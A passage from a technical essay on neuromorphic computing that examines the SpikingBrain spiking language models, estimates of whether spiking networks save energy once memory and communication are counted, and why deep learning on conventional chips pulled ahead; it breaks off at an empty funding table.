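The Academy's researchers began with software. *SpikingBrain* (Pan, Feng and colleagues, 2025) describes two language models with 7 billion and 76 billion weights. The team trained both on hundreds of C550 GPUs from the Chinese company MetaX and did not use neuromorphic chips for training or testing.

Both models are conversions of Qwen2.5-7B, an open model by the Chinese company Alibaba, and the conversion changed the attention mechanism. In standard attention, the model computes three lists of numbers for each token, called a query, a key and a value. It compares the token's query with the keys of all earlier tokens and combines their values according to how well the keys match. A text eight times as long therefore needs about 64 times as many comparisons, and the model has to store every key and value.

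In half of SpikingBrain-7B's layers, the team limited attention to the latest 4,096 tokens. The other half use linear attention, which replaces the stored keys and values with a single grid of numbers, S, of fixed size:

- new S = g × old S + (key × value)
- output = query × new S

Here key × value is a grid of the products of each number in the key with each number in the value, and g sets how much of the old record is kept. Like the running state of the language model on Loihi 2, S is a fading summary of the past. Both new kinds of attention still use queries, keys and values, so the team could copy the weights that produce them from Qwen.

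To help the converted model adjust, the team then trained it on about 150 billion tokens, first in texts of 8,000 tokens and later in texts of 32,000 and 128,000. Pan and colleagues say this is about 98% less than the 10 trillion tokens that training from scratch typically takes. That is a fair measure of the data needed for conversion, but the finished model also depends on the 18 trillion tokens used to train Qwen2.5.

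For the 76-billion-weight model, the team made 16 copies of the part of most layers that processes each token separately, plus one copy shared by all tokens. The 16 copies start out identical and become different during training. A small router sends each token to one of them, so only about 12 billion weights are active for any one token. The model also keeps full attention in four of its 28 layers.

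### How SpikingBrain encodes spikes

SpikingBrain converts the signals between its layers, which are ordinary positive or negative numbers, into spikes in two steps. First, it sets a threshold equal to the average size of the signals divided by a constant, normally 3, then divides each signal by the threshold and rounds to a whole number. Second, it writes that whole number in binary and sends a spike for each 1.

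If the average size is 0.6, the threshold is 0.2. A signal of 1.0 becomes 5, which is 101 in binary and takes two spikes, one worth 1 in the first time step and one worth 4 in the third. A signal of −0.35 becomes −2, which takes one negative spike in the second step. A signal of 0.05 rounds to 0 and produces no spike. An event-driven chip could then add or subtract weights instead of multiplying. An eight-bit number needs at most eight time steps, compared with up to 255 in networks that earlier researchers converted for the first Loihi chip.

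In the 7-billion-weight model, each signal needed 1.13 spikes on average, and about 18% of signals needed none. But the "neurons" lack most of the features that distinguish a spiking neuron. Pan and colleagues removed the leak because it made training slow and unstable, and the time steps only encode a single number. On a GPU, the model calculates directly with whole numbers, so no spikes occur. The spikes are best understood as a number format that would suit an event-driven chip.

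### Scores against the original model

Before adding spikes, Pan and colleagues compared the converted models with Qwen2.5-7B on standard tests. They ran the two comparisons with different software, so Qwen has two sets of scores.

| Test | SpikingBrain 7B | Qwen2.5-7B | SpikingBrain 76B | Qwen2.5-7B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| General knowledge (MMLU) | 65.8 | 74.2 | 73.6 | 75.3 |
| General knowledge in Chinese (CMMLU) | 71.6 | 81.7 | 78.8 | 81.5 |
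| Chinese exam questions (C-Eval) | 69.8 | 81.6 | 78.9 | 81.7 |
| Science questions (ARC-C) | 43.3 | 44.0 | 42.0 | 43.6 |
| Everyday reasoning (HellaSwag) | 70.9 | 72.8 | 73.3 | 73.4 |

The smaller SpikingBrain model kept about 90% of Qwen's performance. The larger one came closer but still scored below Qwen on every test, although it has ten times as many weights and uses more of them for each token. Adding spikes and rounding the weights to eight bits lowered scores by another one to two points on average. After training to follow instructions, the models scored 42.7 and 49.7 on a test of that skill, compared with 73.2 for Qwen's own instruction-trained version. Pan and colleagues claim that their models perform comparably to other open models. This is true of some older ones, such as Mistral-7B and Llama 2, but the models perform worse than the Qwen model they were converted from.

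### Speed on long inputs

The conversion made the model faster on very long texts. The team measured the time to read an input and produce the first new token, adding GPUs in proportion to the input's length. With 1 million tokens on 32 NVIDIA H100s, SpikingBrain-7B took 1.05 seconds and Qwen2.5 took 27.9, a 26.5-fold difference. With 4 million tokens on 128 GPUs, SpikingBrain still took about 1.07 seconds. The paper's headline claim of a more than hundredfold speed-up is for 4 million tokens, but the team could not run Qwen at that length and extrapolated its time from shorter texts.

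The spikes did not contribute to SpikingBrain's speedup. Pan and colleagues tested each change separately on a smaller model with 1.7 billion weights. The new attention cut the time to read 128,000 tokens from 12.6 to 4.7 seconds. Adding only the spikes left it at 12.6, because the GPU was calculating with whole numbers. Restricted attention also doesn't require a brain-inspired design. Mistral-7B, a conventional model from 2023 that looks back over a limited window, took 11.9 seconds to process 128,000 tokens and write a short answer on a single GPU, compared with 12.0 for SpikingBrain-7B and 45.1 for Qwen2.5.

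A fixed-size record also loses detail. In the team's recall test, the converted 1.7-billion-weight model scored 97 out of 100 on texts of 4,000 tokens, which fit inside its attention window. On texts of 8,000 tokens it scored 44, compared with 98 for the original model. The larger SpikingBrain model, which keeps some full attention, beat Qwen on three of six tasks that required understanding texts of up to 128,000 tokens. The slower model may still be preferable for finding one fact in a million-token archive.

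### SpikingBrain2.0 and other successors

*Transactions on Machine Learning Research* published *SpikingBrain* in March 2026, and its developers have released the code. No outside group appears to have replicated the results, so the reported scores and speeds rest on the developers' own tests.

In April the same group converted Alibaba's newer Qwen3-4B into a model of 5 billion weights. Pan, Zhuang and colleagues (2026), in *SpikingBrain2.0*, used only 14 billion tokens for the main conversion, less than a tenth as many as before. Nine of the 36 layers now store the whole text and look up its most relevant blocks, and one keeps full attention, which should help with recall. The model averaged 66.3 on eight tests, against 69.6 for Qwen3-4B, but the gap was much wider on hard problems. On the 2024 AIME, an American mathematics competition for school pupils, it solved 33% of the problems, and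 47% after further training, compared with 77% for the reasoning version of Qwen.

This time the group measured both models on 4 million tokens, using 32 H100s. SpikingBrain2.0 took 46 seconds to produce its first token, and Qwen3 took 470. The tenfold speedup is smaller than the first paper's estimate but better supported.

### Energy use and independence from US chips

Pan and colleagues calculated SpikingBrain's energy savings from published figures for a 45-nanometre chip, rather than measuring them. Adding two 8-bit numbers on that chip uses 0.03 picojoules, so at 1.13 spikes per signal, processing each weight uses about 0.034 picojoules. The paper therefore reports a 43-fold saving over a 16-bit multiply-accumulate, which uses 1.5 picojoules, and a nearly sevenfold saving over an 8-bit one, which uses 0.23. The sevenfold figure is more useful because ordinary chips can also run models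 at eight bits.

Both figures leave out most of what a real chip does. Pan and colleagues acknowledge that memory delivers weights in blocks, so a chip often has to fetch the weights for silent signals too. They also left out the circuits that detect and route spikes.

The second paper comes closer to a measurement. The group designed a circuit that multiplies using spikes and a conventional 8-bit one, then simulated both in detail as 28-nanometre hardware. The spiking circuit took up 71% less area and drew 317 milliwatts, against 593 for the conventional one. That is less than a twofold saving in power. The energy saving could be smaller or even disappear if the spiking circuit takes longer to finish the same multiplication, which is possible because it takes in each number over as many as seven steps.

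Energy claims for other spiking language models of 2026 rely on similar calculations. *Spike-driven Large Language Model* (2026), from the same group, reports a 15-fold energy reduction in one type of layer, but relative to SpikeLLM, which is also a spiking model. *QuantaSpike* (2026) estimates the energy of a single operation within the network and warns that its estimates exclude memory and are not whole-model measurements.

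The group also aimed to show that researchers could build large models without NVIDIA's hardware, and it has direct evidence for this. Training on the MetaX cluster ran for more than two weeks without interruption. It used 23.4% of the processors' theoretical capacity, close to the 25.8% the team measured on NVIDIA's A800. A MetaX C550 ran the finished 7-billion-weight model at 77% to 93% of the speed of NVIDIA's A100 and did best on longer texts. The team had to use older versions of its programming tools because the newer ones were incompatible with MetaX's software.

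These results would matter to a Chinese laboratory that could not buy American processors, but neuromorphic computing contributed little to them, since the C550 is a conventional GPU. The experiment also involved only converting an existing model, which takes a small fraction of the computing needed to train one from scratch. The team ran its main speed tests on NVIDIA H100s and returned to NVIDIA chips to train SpikingBrain2.0, using just under 7,000 A100 hours for the language model and a version that also handles images.

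## Do spikes save energy?

Pan and colleagues estimated SpikingBrain's energy savings by counting arithmetic operations and multiplying the count by a published figure for the energy per operation. Many of the claims for spiking networks depend on this widely used method. *A Comprehensive Review of Spiking Neural Networks* (2023) reports some of the largest savings, up to a thousandfold over conventional networks. But the method leaves out the energy a chip uses for memory, and including it can reverse the result.

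### The usual formula

A dense layer performs one multiply-accumulate (MAC) for each weight, while a spiking layer performs one addition for each spike that reaches a synapse. This gives two estimates:

- dense energy = synapses × energy per MAC
- spiking energy = synapses × spikes per step × steps × energy per addition

"Spikes per step" is the average number of spikes each sending neuron emits in one time step, and cannot exceed 1. The number of steps matters because a spiking network usually needs several to represent a graded value, while a dense network runs once.

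The energies per operation often come from figures that Mark Horowitz, an engineer at Stanford, published in 2014 for chips with 45-nanometre features. *Binarized Neural Networks* (Hubara, Soudry and El-Yaniv, 2016) reproduces them. Multiplying two 32-bit floating-point numbers takes 3.7 picojoules and adding them takes 0.9, so a multiply-accumulate operation (MAC), which does one of each, takes 4.6.

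If the inputs to a layer with one million weights each emit 0.2 spikes per step for four steps, each synapse receives an average of 0.8 spikes. The spiking layer uses 0.72 microjoules, less than a sixth of the 4.6 microjoules that the dense layer uses.

*Attacking the Spike* (2022), a study of the security of spiking networks, uses the same two energies and estimates that ordinary networks use 1.78 to 12.61 times as much energy as spiking ones. In the 1.78 case, the spiking network performed almost three times as many operations as its ordinary counterpart but still used less energy, because the formula assumes that an addition takes a fifth of the energy of a MAC. The researchers called their estimate pessimistic because it ignored the savings in data movement that they expected from neuromorphic chips. *SNNLP* (2024), on spiking networks for language, also counts only arithmetic and leaves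 memory to future work.

### Adding the memory

Efficient chips seldom run trained networks in 32-bit floating point. A more realistic design uses 8-bit integer weights and a 32-bit running sum. By Horowitz's figures, the multiplication then takes 0.2 picojoules and the addition 0.1. This cuts the advantage of skipping the multiplication from fivefold to threefold.

Reading 64 bits from a small 8-kilobyte memory takes 10 picojoules. Fetching an 8-bit weight therefore takes 1.25 picojoules, about 12 times the energy of the addition that uses it. A spiking neuron must also store a membrane potential. If the potential is 32 bits, reading it takes 5 picojoules, and writing it back takes about the same.

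| What the estimate includes | Dense layer | Spiking layer |
|---|---|---|
| 32-bit floating-point arithmetic only | 4.6 µJ | 0.72 µJ |
| 8-bit weights and 32-bit sums, arithmetic only | 0.30 µJ | 0.08 µJ |
| The same, plus fetching the weights | 1.55 µJ | 1.08 µJ |
| The same, plus reading and writing a potential for each spike | 1.55 µJ | 9.08 µJ |
| The same, with 0.02 spikes per step instead of 0.2 | 1.55 µJ | 0.91 µJ |

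In the fourth row the spiking layer uses almost six times as much energy as the dense one, although neither network has changed since the second row. In the last row the spiking layer again uses less energy than the dense one, because its neurons fire a tenth as often. The two layers use equal energy at about 0.034 spikes per step, or roughly one input in 30 firing at each step.

### How the chip's design changes the result

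The fourth row assumes that the chip updates a potential in memory every time a spike arrives. A chip can instead add up all the spikes of a time step in a register, a tiny store inside the arithmetic circuit, and update each potential once per step. For a layer with 1,000 inputs and 1,000 outputs, four steps then require 4,000 updates at 10 picojoules each, or 0.04 microjoules. This brings the spiking layer's total to 1.12 microjoules, about a quarter less than the dense layer uses. However, the chip has to wait until the end of each step, so it reacts more slowly to each spike.

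The example also assumes that all memory is small and close to the arithmetic circuits. A million 8-bit weights would fill about 120 of the 8-kilobyte blocks, so the chip has to spread the blocks out among those circuits. Neuromorphic chips do this. *From RISC-V Cores to Neuromorphic Arrays* (Yousefzadeh, 2025) gives a step-by-step description of the SENECA processor, in which each core keeps its own weights and neuron states. By Horowitz's figures, reading from a one-megabyte memory takes ten times as much energy as reading from an 8-kilobyte block, so a design that kept the potentials there would do much worse than the table suggests. But a dense chip can also put its memory beside its arithmetic circuits, as NorthPole does without spikes.

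Dense chips can also skip zeros. Many units in ordinary networks output exactly zero, and a chip that detects this doesn't have to fetch the weight or multiply by it. The dense layer's 1.55 microjoules falls to about 0.78 if half the inputs are zero, and to 0.31 if 80% are, compared with 1.12 for the spiking layer. The spiking layer would have to fire much less often to match that. At 0.02 spikes per step, with one membrane potential update per step, it would use about 0.15 microjoules.

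The example still omits the energy the dense chip uses to fetch its inputs, which favours the dense chip, and the energy used to carry spikes from one core to another, which favours the spiking chip.

### Re-examining the savings

*To Spike or Not To Spike* (Ottati, Gao and colleagues, 2023) does count the energy used to read inputs. It calculates the energy needed for one output of a convolution, in which a filter of 4,608 weights covers part of an image. The ordinary version takes 24.1 nanojoules. The spiking version takes 13.1 nanojoules per time step, mainly because a chip can pack eight one-bit spikes into the space of one 8-bit input. But a spiking network needs at least two steps, which take 26.2 nanojoules, because with only one it would be an ordinary network whose signals are rounded to a single bit. The paper assumes that reading a byte from memory takes 2.5 picojoules, twice what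 Horowitz's figure implies. With the correct figure, the ordinary version takes about 12.6 nanojoules and the spiking version 6.6 per step, so the spiking version still uses more energy from the second step onward.

In 2023, Manon Dampfhoffer and colleagues studied whether spikes save energy by combining theoretical limits on spike activity and data reuse with case studies of Eyeriss, an accelerator for ordinary deep networks. They included both on-chip and off-chip memory. *Are SNNs Truly Energy-efficient?* (2023) argued that operation counts ignore memory access and communication, and instead tested spiking networks on detailed models of one digital and one analogue design.

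*Reconsidering the Energy Efficiency of Spiking Neural Networks Inference from Analytical Perspectives* (Yan, Bai and colleagues, 2024) gives the clearest thresholds for when spikes save energy. It pairs each spiking network with an ordinary twin that has the same layers and weights and can express the same range of values. For example, a neuron that can spike at most once per step sends between zero and five spikes over five steps, which gives six possible values. An ordinary network can encode six values in three bits. The twins differ only in how they represent and send their signals, so the comparison isolates the effect of spikes.

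Their estimate covers arithmetic, weight fetches, one read and one write of each potential per step, and traffic between cores. They let the ordinary twin skip zeros and assumed that 80% of its signals were zero. They used 3 picojoules for carrying a spike to the neighbouring core, based on published figures for Intel's first Loihi chip, and 0.25 picojoules per bit for ordinary data, which they measured on their own circuit. A spike takes more energy per bit because it travels as a separate packet with its own routing information, while ordinary data travels in a continuous stream.

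With five time steps, spikes saved energy only if neurons fired in fewer than about 5.7% of steps. With three steps the limit was about 8%, and with one step about 30%. Yan and colleagues then raised and lowered each energy value by half. Changing the energy of moving data shifted the 5.7% limit to between 3.4% and 10.8%, while changing the energy of an addition or a MAC shifted it by at most 0.05 percentage points. The usual formula depends on additions using little energy, but this hardly matters once the estimate includes memory and communication.

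They also measured how often the neurons fire in trained networks and put those rates into their model.

| Network and task | Time steps | Accuracy of the spiking network | Spiking energy ÷ twin's energy |
|---|---|---|---|
| VGG16, CIFAR-10 photographs | 3 | 82.1% | 0.99 |
| VGG16, CIFAR-10 photographs | 5 | 91.8% | 1.41 |
| VGG16, CIFAR-10 photographs | 7 | 93.1% | 2.24 |
| RepVGG, ImageNet photographs | 10 | 78.2% | 2.23 |
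| Llama 2, 7 billion weights | 15 | not given | 3.79 |

Spiking saves energy in only one of the table's comparisons, by 1%, and the same network is ten percentage points more accurate when it runs for more steps. Language models do worst because their neurons fire so often, about a third of the time in a set of smaller language tasks. At that rate, both the spiking model and its twin use less energy if they stream every value, including zeros. The spiking model then sends 15 one-bit signals for every four-bit number its twin sends. That is 3.75 times as many bits, almost exactly the ratio that Yan and colleagues calculated.

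Ordinary networks can avoid multiplication too. A chip can process an ordinary signal one binary digit at a time and add a shifted copy of the weight for each 1, which is how SpikingBrain's "spikes" would work on suitable hardware. Yan and colleagues found that the non-zero signals in VGG16 had, on average, only 1.1 to 1.3 binary digits equal to 1. The spiking network beat this design in one of 12 configurations, by 0.2%.

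All these energies are calculated, and they depend heavily on how much energy a spike is assumed to take to carry. In the standard case, a spike takes 12 times as much as an ordinary bit, and spikes used less energy overall in one of the 12 VGG16 configurations. At four times as much, they used less in 11, and at equal energy, in all 12. A low-energy way to deliver spikes could therefore overturn the conclusion for networks like this one. Yan and colleagues estimate that encoding each value in the timing of a single spike, as in the BrainScaleS experiments with handwritten digits, would give spikes the lower energy in seven of the 12 configurations, by up to a third. They calculated this from recorded activity and did not train new networks to check the accuracy.

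Training is harder still for spiking networks, because the error must pass back through every time step as well as every layer. *SATA* (2022), which describes an accelerator for training spiking networks, reports that they take 1.27 times as much energy to train as ordinary networks, even when the hardware skips silent neurons. The ratio was 2.74 in the backward pass.

### Estimates that favour spikes

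Lemaire, Novac and colleagues (2022) reached the opposite conclusion in *An Analytical Estimation of Spiking Neural Networks Energy Efficiency*. They noted that few studies had proved the low-power claims and proposed a way to estimate energy use that does not depend on any particular chip. By their estimate, spiking networks were six to eight times more efficient than ordinary ones on still images, changing data and data from event-based sensors. But Yan and colleagues' results suggest that no such general figure can be reliable, because which type of network uses less energy depends on how much energy the chip uses to deliver a spike.

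Kranzlmüller, Esser and Kutyniok (2026), in *Towards an Expressivity-Normalized Energy-Demand Comparison of ANNs, RNNs, and SNNs*, object to comparing networks of the same size and instead divide each network's energy by its expressivity, meaning how finely it can split up the possible inputs. In theory, a single layer of w spiking neurons running for T steps can separate up to 2^(T·w) regions, and an ordinary network with L layers of the same width up to 2^(L·w), so each time step counts for as much as an extra layer. By this measure, ordinary networks are more efficient only under specific conditions, and longer input sequences give spiking networks an advantage over an ordinary network of fixed depth.

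This is a reasonable point about signals that unfold over time, where a spiking network's time steps are part of the task rather than extra computation needed to encode a still image. The practical advantage is probably smaller than the theoretical one, though. Kranzlmüller and colleagues assume that ordinary networks never skip zeros, and their formulas give upper limits that real networks may not reach. When they counted regions in small networks, the number grew considerably faster with width in the ordinary network than in the spiking one.

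### What the measurements show

Manufacturers' efficiency ratings are a poor guide to whether spikes save energy. Katti and colleagues list Loihi 2 at 15 trillion operations per second per watt, SpiNNaker2 at 6.4 and NVIDIA's H100 at 5.65, which puts both neuromorphic chips ahead. The Loihi 2 figure matches Intel's published figure for Hala Point, and that figure appears to include operations that the chip skipped. SpiNNaker2's designers later measured at most 2.7 on the finished chip, less than half the H100's rating.

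Measurements of complete tasks are more informative. Ottati and colleagues collected published results for chips that classify ImageNet photographs, including three with 28-nanometre features. Dividing each chip's power by the number of images it classifies per second gives the energy per image.

| Type of chip | Network | Accuracy | Energy per image |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spiking | ResNet18 | 66.8% | 1.95 mJ |
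| Ordinary | ResNet50 | 76.9% | 1.1 mJ |
| Mixed | ResNet50 | 77.1% | 0.28 mJ |

The spiking chip ran the smaller network but used the most energy, and it was the least accurate. The mixed chip, which has both ordinary and spiking circuits, used a quarter of the ordinary chip's energy, though some of that saving may come from other design improvements. Ottati and colleagues still think that combining ordinary and spiking networks may be the best solution.

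Differences between neuromorphic chips can be larger than any of these. Yousefzadeh compares three chips running a fully connected network. Loihi used 372 microjoules per answer, 52 times as much as SpiNNaker2's 7.1, and an early version of SENECA used 34. In brain simulation, too, GPUs used less energy per synaptic event than the original SpiNNaker machine, although it was built for spikes.

### Keyword spotting and NeuroBench

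Keyword spotting, in which a device listens continuously for a word or phrase such as the one that wakes a smart speaker, is a common test for low-power chips. The networks are small and the sound arrives as a single live stream, so a GPU has nothing to batch. Intel's 2021 survey, which included keyword networks, found that Loihi usually used less energy than ordinary processors given one input at a time. The survey didn't isolate the effect of spikes, because the machines also differed in size, memory and purpose.

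*NeuroBench* (Yik, Van den Berghe and colleagues, 2023) reviewed earlier benchmarks of keyword spotting, video processing and optimisation. It concluded that the studies had shown advantages for neuromorphic systems, but on tasks too different to compare. About 100 researchers from universities and companies, including Intel and the neuromorphic chip maker SynSense, developed NeuroBench to provide a common standard.

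One part of NeuroBench compares algorithms independently of hardware, by measuring memory use and counting additions and MACs. In one task, a network predicts a monkey's movements from 192 channels of recordings from its motor cortex. A small spiking network used on average 551 of a possible 9,700 additions per prediction, and was about as accurate as an ordinary network of similar size. The ordinary network also had many silent units, but a normalisation step turned their zeros into other numbers, so a chip could not have skipped them. Changing the spiking network to make it more accurate raised the number of operations about a hundredfold. Yik and colleagues warn that these counts do not translate directly into energy use.

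The other part measures whole systems. In its acoustic test, a device classifies one second of sound as coming from an airport, a street, a bus or a park. Hearing aids and headphones could use this to adjust themselves. SynSense's Xylo chip running a spiking network used 33.4 times less energy per decision than a small general-purpose board, the Arduino Nano 33 BLE, running an ordinary convolutional network.

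The 33-fold saving was measured on a realistic task, so it is better evidence than the operation counts. But Xylo is a specialised neural network chip and the Arduino is not, so a low-power accelerator for ordinary networks would have been a stronger baseline. The figure also covers only dynamic energy, the energy a device uses while working beyond what it draws when idle. NeuroBench calls for teams to report idle power as well as active power. An always-on sensor is idle most of the time, so idle power may determine its battery life.

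### Sparse signals and event cameras

Spikes are most likely to save energy when the input is sparse. An ordinary camera sends every pixel of every frame, even if nothing has moved. In an event camera, each pixel sends a signal only when its brightness changes. A 640 × 480 camera taking 30 frames a second sends about 9.2 million pixel values a second. If only 1% of the pixels change between frames, an event camera of the same size sends about 92,000 events a second. Each event has to carry the pixel's address, so at four bytes an event and one byte a pixel value, the data falls about 25-fold instead of a hundredfold.

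A spiking network can take these events directly, without first collecting them into frames, because its neurons hold a fading record of recent ones. The chip does little work while the scene is still. Silicon cochleas, microphones that turn sound into spikes, suit spiking networks in the same way. Yousefzadeh compares this with the brain, where only 1% to 10% of neurons are usually active at any moment. Much of that range lies below the thresholds Yan and colleagues calculated.

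The advantage depends on how much of the scene changes. A security camera facing an empty corridor produces almost no events, but when a drone turns quickly, most of the scene moves across the sensor at once. If half the pixels changed between frames, the event camera in the example would send twice as much data as the ordinary one, and the network behind it would have far more spikes to process. The method can work on a moving vehicle, though. Katti and colleagues report that an insect-sized drone has flown with its vision and control system running on Loihi. They consider low-power, real-time sensing in robots and other small devices the most promising near-term use for neuromorphic chips, with the training done beforehand on ordinary hardware.

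In 2023 Ottati and colleagues found that researchers were not trying the leading spiking models and chips on tasks with event cameras and silicon cochleas, the sensors that suit them best. Spiking chips were about as efficient as ordinary ones on tasks involving sequences, but less efficient on still images, which made up much of the field's testing.

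## Why deep learning on ordinary chips pulled ahead

Energy savings alone would not have put neuromorphic hardware ahead, because technology companies have been willing to pay very large electricity bills for capable AI. The wider gap is in capability. The models that now write software and prove theorems are ordinary deep networks trained on GPUs and similar chips, and no spiking network has matched them. Some researchers blame the difficulty of training spiking networks, or the lucky fit between deep learning and existing GPUs. Others point to money, to the goals that neuromorphic projects chose, or to ordinary chip makers adopting the useful ideas. These explanations are compatible, but the history of the projects supports some much better than others.

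### Why a spike is hard to train

Backpropagation calculates how much each weight contributed to an error by multiplying a chain of slopes. Each slope gives the change in one quantity for a small change in the one before it. In a spiking neuron, one of these slopes relates the spike to the membrane potential. The spike is 1 if the potential reaches the threshold and 0 if it does not. Neftci, Mostafa and Zenke (2019), in *Surrogate Gradient Learning in Spiking Neural Networks*, explain that this slope is zero everywhere except at the threshold, where it is undefined. A single zero makes the whole product zero, so the weights receive no correction, even if the neuron came close to firing when it should have.

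Researchers get round this with a surrogate gradient. They leave the spike as it is when the network runs, but during training they replace its slope with that of a smooth curve. For a neuron with a threshold of 1, one possible choice is

slope = 1 / (1 + 10 · |U − 1|)²

Suppose one input spike raised the neuron's potential to 0.9, but the neuron should have fired. The error signal is −1, meaning that a spike would have reduced the error.

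- With the true slope, the gradient is −1 × 0 × 1 = 0, and the weight stays the same.
- With the surrogate slope, it is −1 × 0.25 × 1 = −0.25. Training moves the weight in the opposite direction, here by half the gradient, so the weight rises by 0.125. The same input now raises the potential to 1.025, and the neuron fires.

If the potential had been only 0.2, the surrogate slope would have been about 0.012 and the weight would barely have changed. Training therefore mainly adjusts neurons whose potential was close to the threshold.

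IBM's team used this idea to train networks for TrueNorth, and the Heidelberg group used it for BrainScaleS-2. Neftci and colleagues list several curves that have worked, which suggests that the exact shape matters little. The Heidelberg group also calculated exact gradients for spike times. *Elucidating the theoretical underpinnings of surrogate gradient learning in spiking neural networks* (2024) points out that this alternative can move existing spikes but needs extra mechanisms to create or remove them, and that a silent neuron has no spike time to adjust.

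By the late 2010s, researchers could train spiking networks with several layers. The missing gradient helps explain why IBM's programmers were still assembling TrueNorth's networks by hand in 2013, but not why spiking networks still trail deep learning in 2026.

### The memory needed to train through time

A spiking neuron's potential depends on its earlier inputs, so an error at the last time step may come from a spike many steps before. The standard way to trace such errors is backpropagation through time, which treats each time step as a copy of the network with the same weights and passes the error backwards through every copy. The training software must store each neuron's state at each step until the error reaches it, so the memory for one layer grows with N × T, where N is the number of neurons and T the number of steps.

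For each training example, an ordinary layer of 1,000 units has to store 1,000 values, or 4 kilobytes at four bytes a value. A spiking layer of the same size that runs for 1,000 steps has to store a million values, or 4 megabytes. Software can instead carry the necessary information forward as the network runs, so that memory doesn't grow with the number of steps. But Neftci and colleagues calculate that the full version of this method needs memory proportional to N³, where N is the number of units. For the same layer, that is a billion values, or 4 gigabytes. Approximate versions reduce this to N² or N.

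Neftci and colleagues (2019) cited gesture-recognition networks whose size was limited by the memory of the GPU that trained them. Memory was still a problem in 2026, when Pagkalos and Poirazi published *Decoupling the clocks of learning and computing in spiking neural networks*. They trained a network with one hidden layer to read handwritten digits, showing it each image for 50 milliseconds, divided into between 50 and 2,000 steps. At 2,000 steps, backpropagation through time took almost three times as long as their own method, ChronoProp, and used 21.7 times the memory. ChronoProp counts each neuron's spikes over a window of many steps. It takes the slope it needs for training from a measured curve that relates the neuron's input current to its number of spikes, so the software keeps only one count per window.

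Long chains of steps can also make training fail. Pagkalos and Poirazi trained recurrent networks to recognise 35 spoken commands, using steps of 0.1 milliseconds. Backpropagation through time reached 26.4% accuracy and ChronoProp 65.0%. Across all their tests of this kind on speech, 41 of 400 runs with backpropagation through time became unstable, compared with none for ChronoProp. With steps of 1 millisecond, backpropagation through time was more accurate in three of four comparisons. It therefore does worst with the short steps that best approximate an analogue chip's continuous behaviour, which are the steps designers of such chips most need.

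Other groups are also trying to avoid the memory demands of backpropagation through time. *SpikingGamma* (2026) describes a method that learns step by step, uses nearly the same amount of memory as the number of steps increases, and closes much of the accuracy gap to backpropagation through time. *An FPGA-Based Spiking Neural Network for Spatiotemporal Pattern Learning and Classification* (2026) uses a forward-only method because backpropagation through time needs too much memory and computation for small devices. These results suggest that the extra memory use is avoidable, but the tests are still on small tasks such as recognizing spoken words and gestures, and the methods may not work on a language model.

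### Learning rules without a backward pass

Neuromorphic designers had hoped to avoid backpropagation altogether by using local learning rules, but spike-timing-dependent plasticity has no access to the network's errors.

Backpropagation sends each error back through the same weights that carried the signal forward, but a synapse on a chip usually has no access to the weights of the next layer. Feedback alignment sends the errors back through fixed random weights instead. During training, the forward weights gradually come to agree in part with the random ones, so the errors that arrive are roughly useful. Neftci and colleagues report little loss of accuracy on some benchmarks. In 2018, Sergey Bartunov and colleagues, including Geoffrey Hinton, tried feedback alignment and related methods on ImageNet, a harder task, and all did much worse than backpropagation.

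Christian Mayr, who led the development of SpiNNaker2 in Dresden, also told the Leipzig newspaper L-IZ (2025) that no algorithm can train detailed models from neuroscience as effectively as current AI models can be trained. His team therefore borrowed general principles, such as keeping memory close to computation, instead of imitating individual neurons and synapses.

The difficulty of training neuromorphic systems fits the record better than any other single explanation. The strongest deep-network results on TrueNorth, BrainScaleS-2 and Loihi came from backpropagation on conventional computers, and SpikingBrain's weights came from a model that Alibaba had trained conventionally. Learning on the chip itself was used to adjust a network's last layer, correct a robot arm, and memorize ten gas samples. Nobody had a learning rule that worked at scale in the way DARPA had wanted in 2008.

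### The hardware lottery

Hooker (2020) argues in *The Hardware Lottery* that a research idea can win because it suits the available hardware and software, rather than because it is better than its rivals. Her main example is deep learning, which unsuitable hardware held back for decades. Researchers had invented backpropagation by 1963 and combined it with convolutional networks by 1989, but most of the field took deep networks seriously only about twenty years later. Ordinary processors multiplied matrices too slowly, because every number had to pass through a narrow channel to and from memory. Several groups built special machines for neural networks in the 1980s and 1990s, but these had no consumer market to pay for successive versions, and most disappeared. Thinking Machines, which made an unconventional parallel computer called the Connection Machine, went bankrupt after its DARPA funding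 ended.

The video game market paid for the development of GPUs, the hardware that deep learning needed. A GPU draws a scene by doing the same simple calculation on many pixels at once, and this parallelism happens to suit the dense layers of a neural network. Hooker illustrates the advantage of GPUs with two experiments. In 2012 Google researchers used 16,000 processor cores to train a network that could recognise cats, and a year later another team solved the same task with two processor cores and four GPUs.

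AlexNet, a convolutional network, changed the field when it won the 2012 ImageNet contest, which supplied 1.2 million training photographs in 1,000 categories. Alex Krizhevsky, Ilya Sutskever and Hinton built it at the University of Toronto. It was too large for the 3 gigabytes of memory on one gaming graphics card, so they split it across two and trained it for five to six days. Its five best guesses missed the right category for 15.3% of test images, against 26.2% for the next best entry.

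Neuromorphic chips had no existing mass market to pay for their development, as GPUs had in gaming. Hooker puts the price of a new chip design at $30–80 million and two to three years of work, and she lists neuromorphic computing among the directions that struggle for funding because they have no immediate commercial use. Software is another disadvantage. Kudithipudi and colleagues note that deep-learning programmers can use PyTorch, which calculates gradients automatically and runs on many kinds of chip, while neuromorphic tools often require knowledge of the chip's circuits, and moving a model from one chip to another is difficult. Innatera, a Dutch maker of neuromorphic chips, launched a shared platform in March 2026 to address this problem. Balan (2026), in *Innatera Launches Synfire to Unify the Neuromorphic Ecosystem*, calls the field's fragmentation one of the most critical barriers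 to scaling it.

The hardware lottery can also help an already successful design stay dominant. Hooker cites capsule networks, an unusual design for recognising images that runs reasonably well on ordinary processors but very slowly on GPUs, because chip makers have tuned GPUs so closely to matrix multiplication. *Beyond Moore's Law* (2025) similarly warns that chips designed around today's standard language models may discourage work on alternatives, such as models that write text by gradually refining a whole passage.

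Hooker's argument implies that spiking networks should do much better once someone builds machines for them. IBM, Intel, Manchester, Heidelberg and Zhejiang all built such machines, which gave large gains on a few suitable problems but did not make spiking networks more accurate than ordinary ones. GPUs also simulated the cortical microcircuit using less energy than SpiNNaker. Poor hardware therefore cannot be the main reason that spiking networks learned less, although it may partly explain why fewer people worked on them.

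### How much money each side had

Published funding figures for the neuromorphic projects are incomplete, but they are enough to show the difference in scale. The Human Brain Project's total covers all its research, not just neuromorphic computing. *Sparxity sells brain-inspired sparse AI systems* (Peddie, 2026) reports that SpiNNcloud, the Dresden company that sells SpiNNaker2 machines, has raised $90 million. That sum probably includes the €10 million that, according to EBRAINS's *Brain-Tech in action*, the European Innovation Council awarded in June 2025.

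| Recipient or spender | Amount | Period |
|---|---|---|
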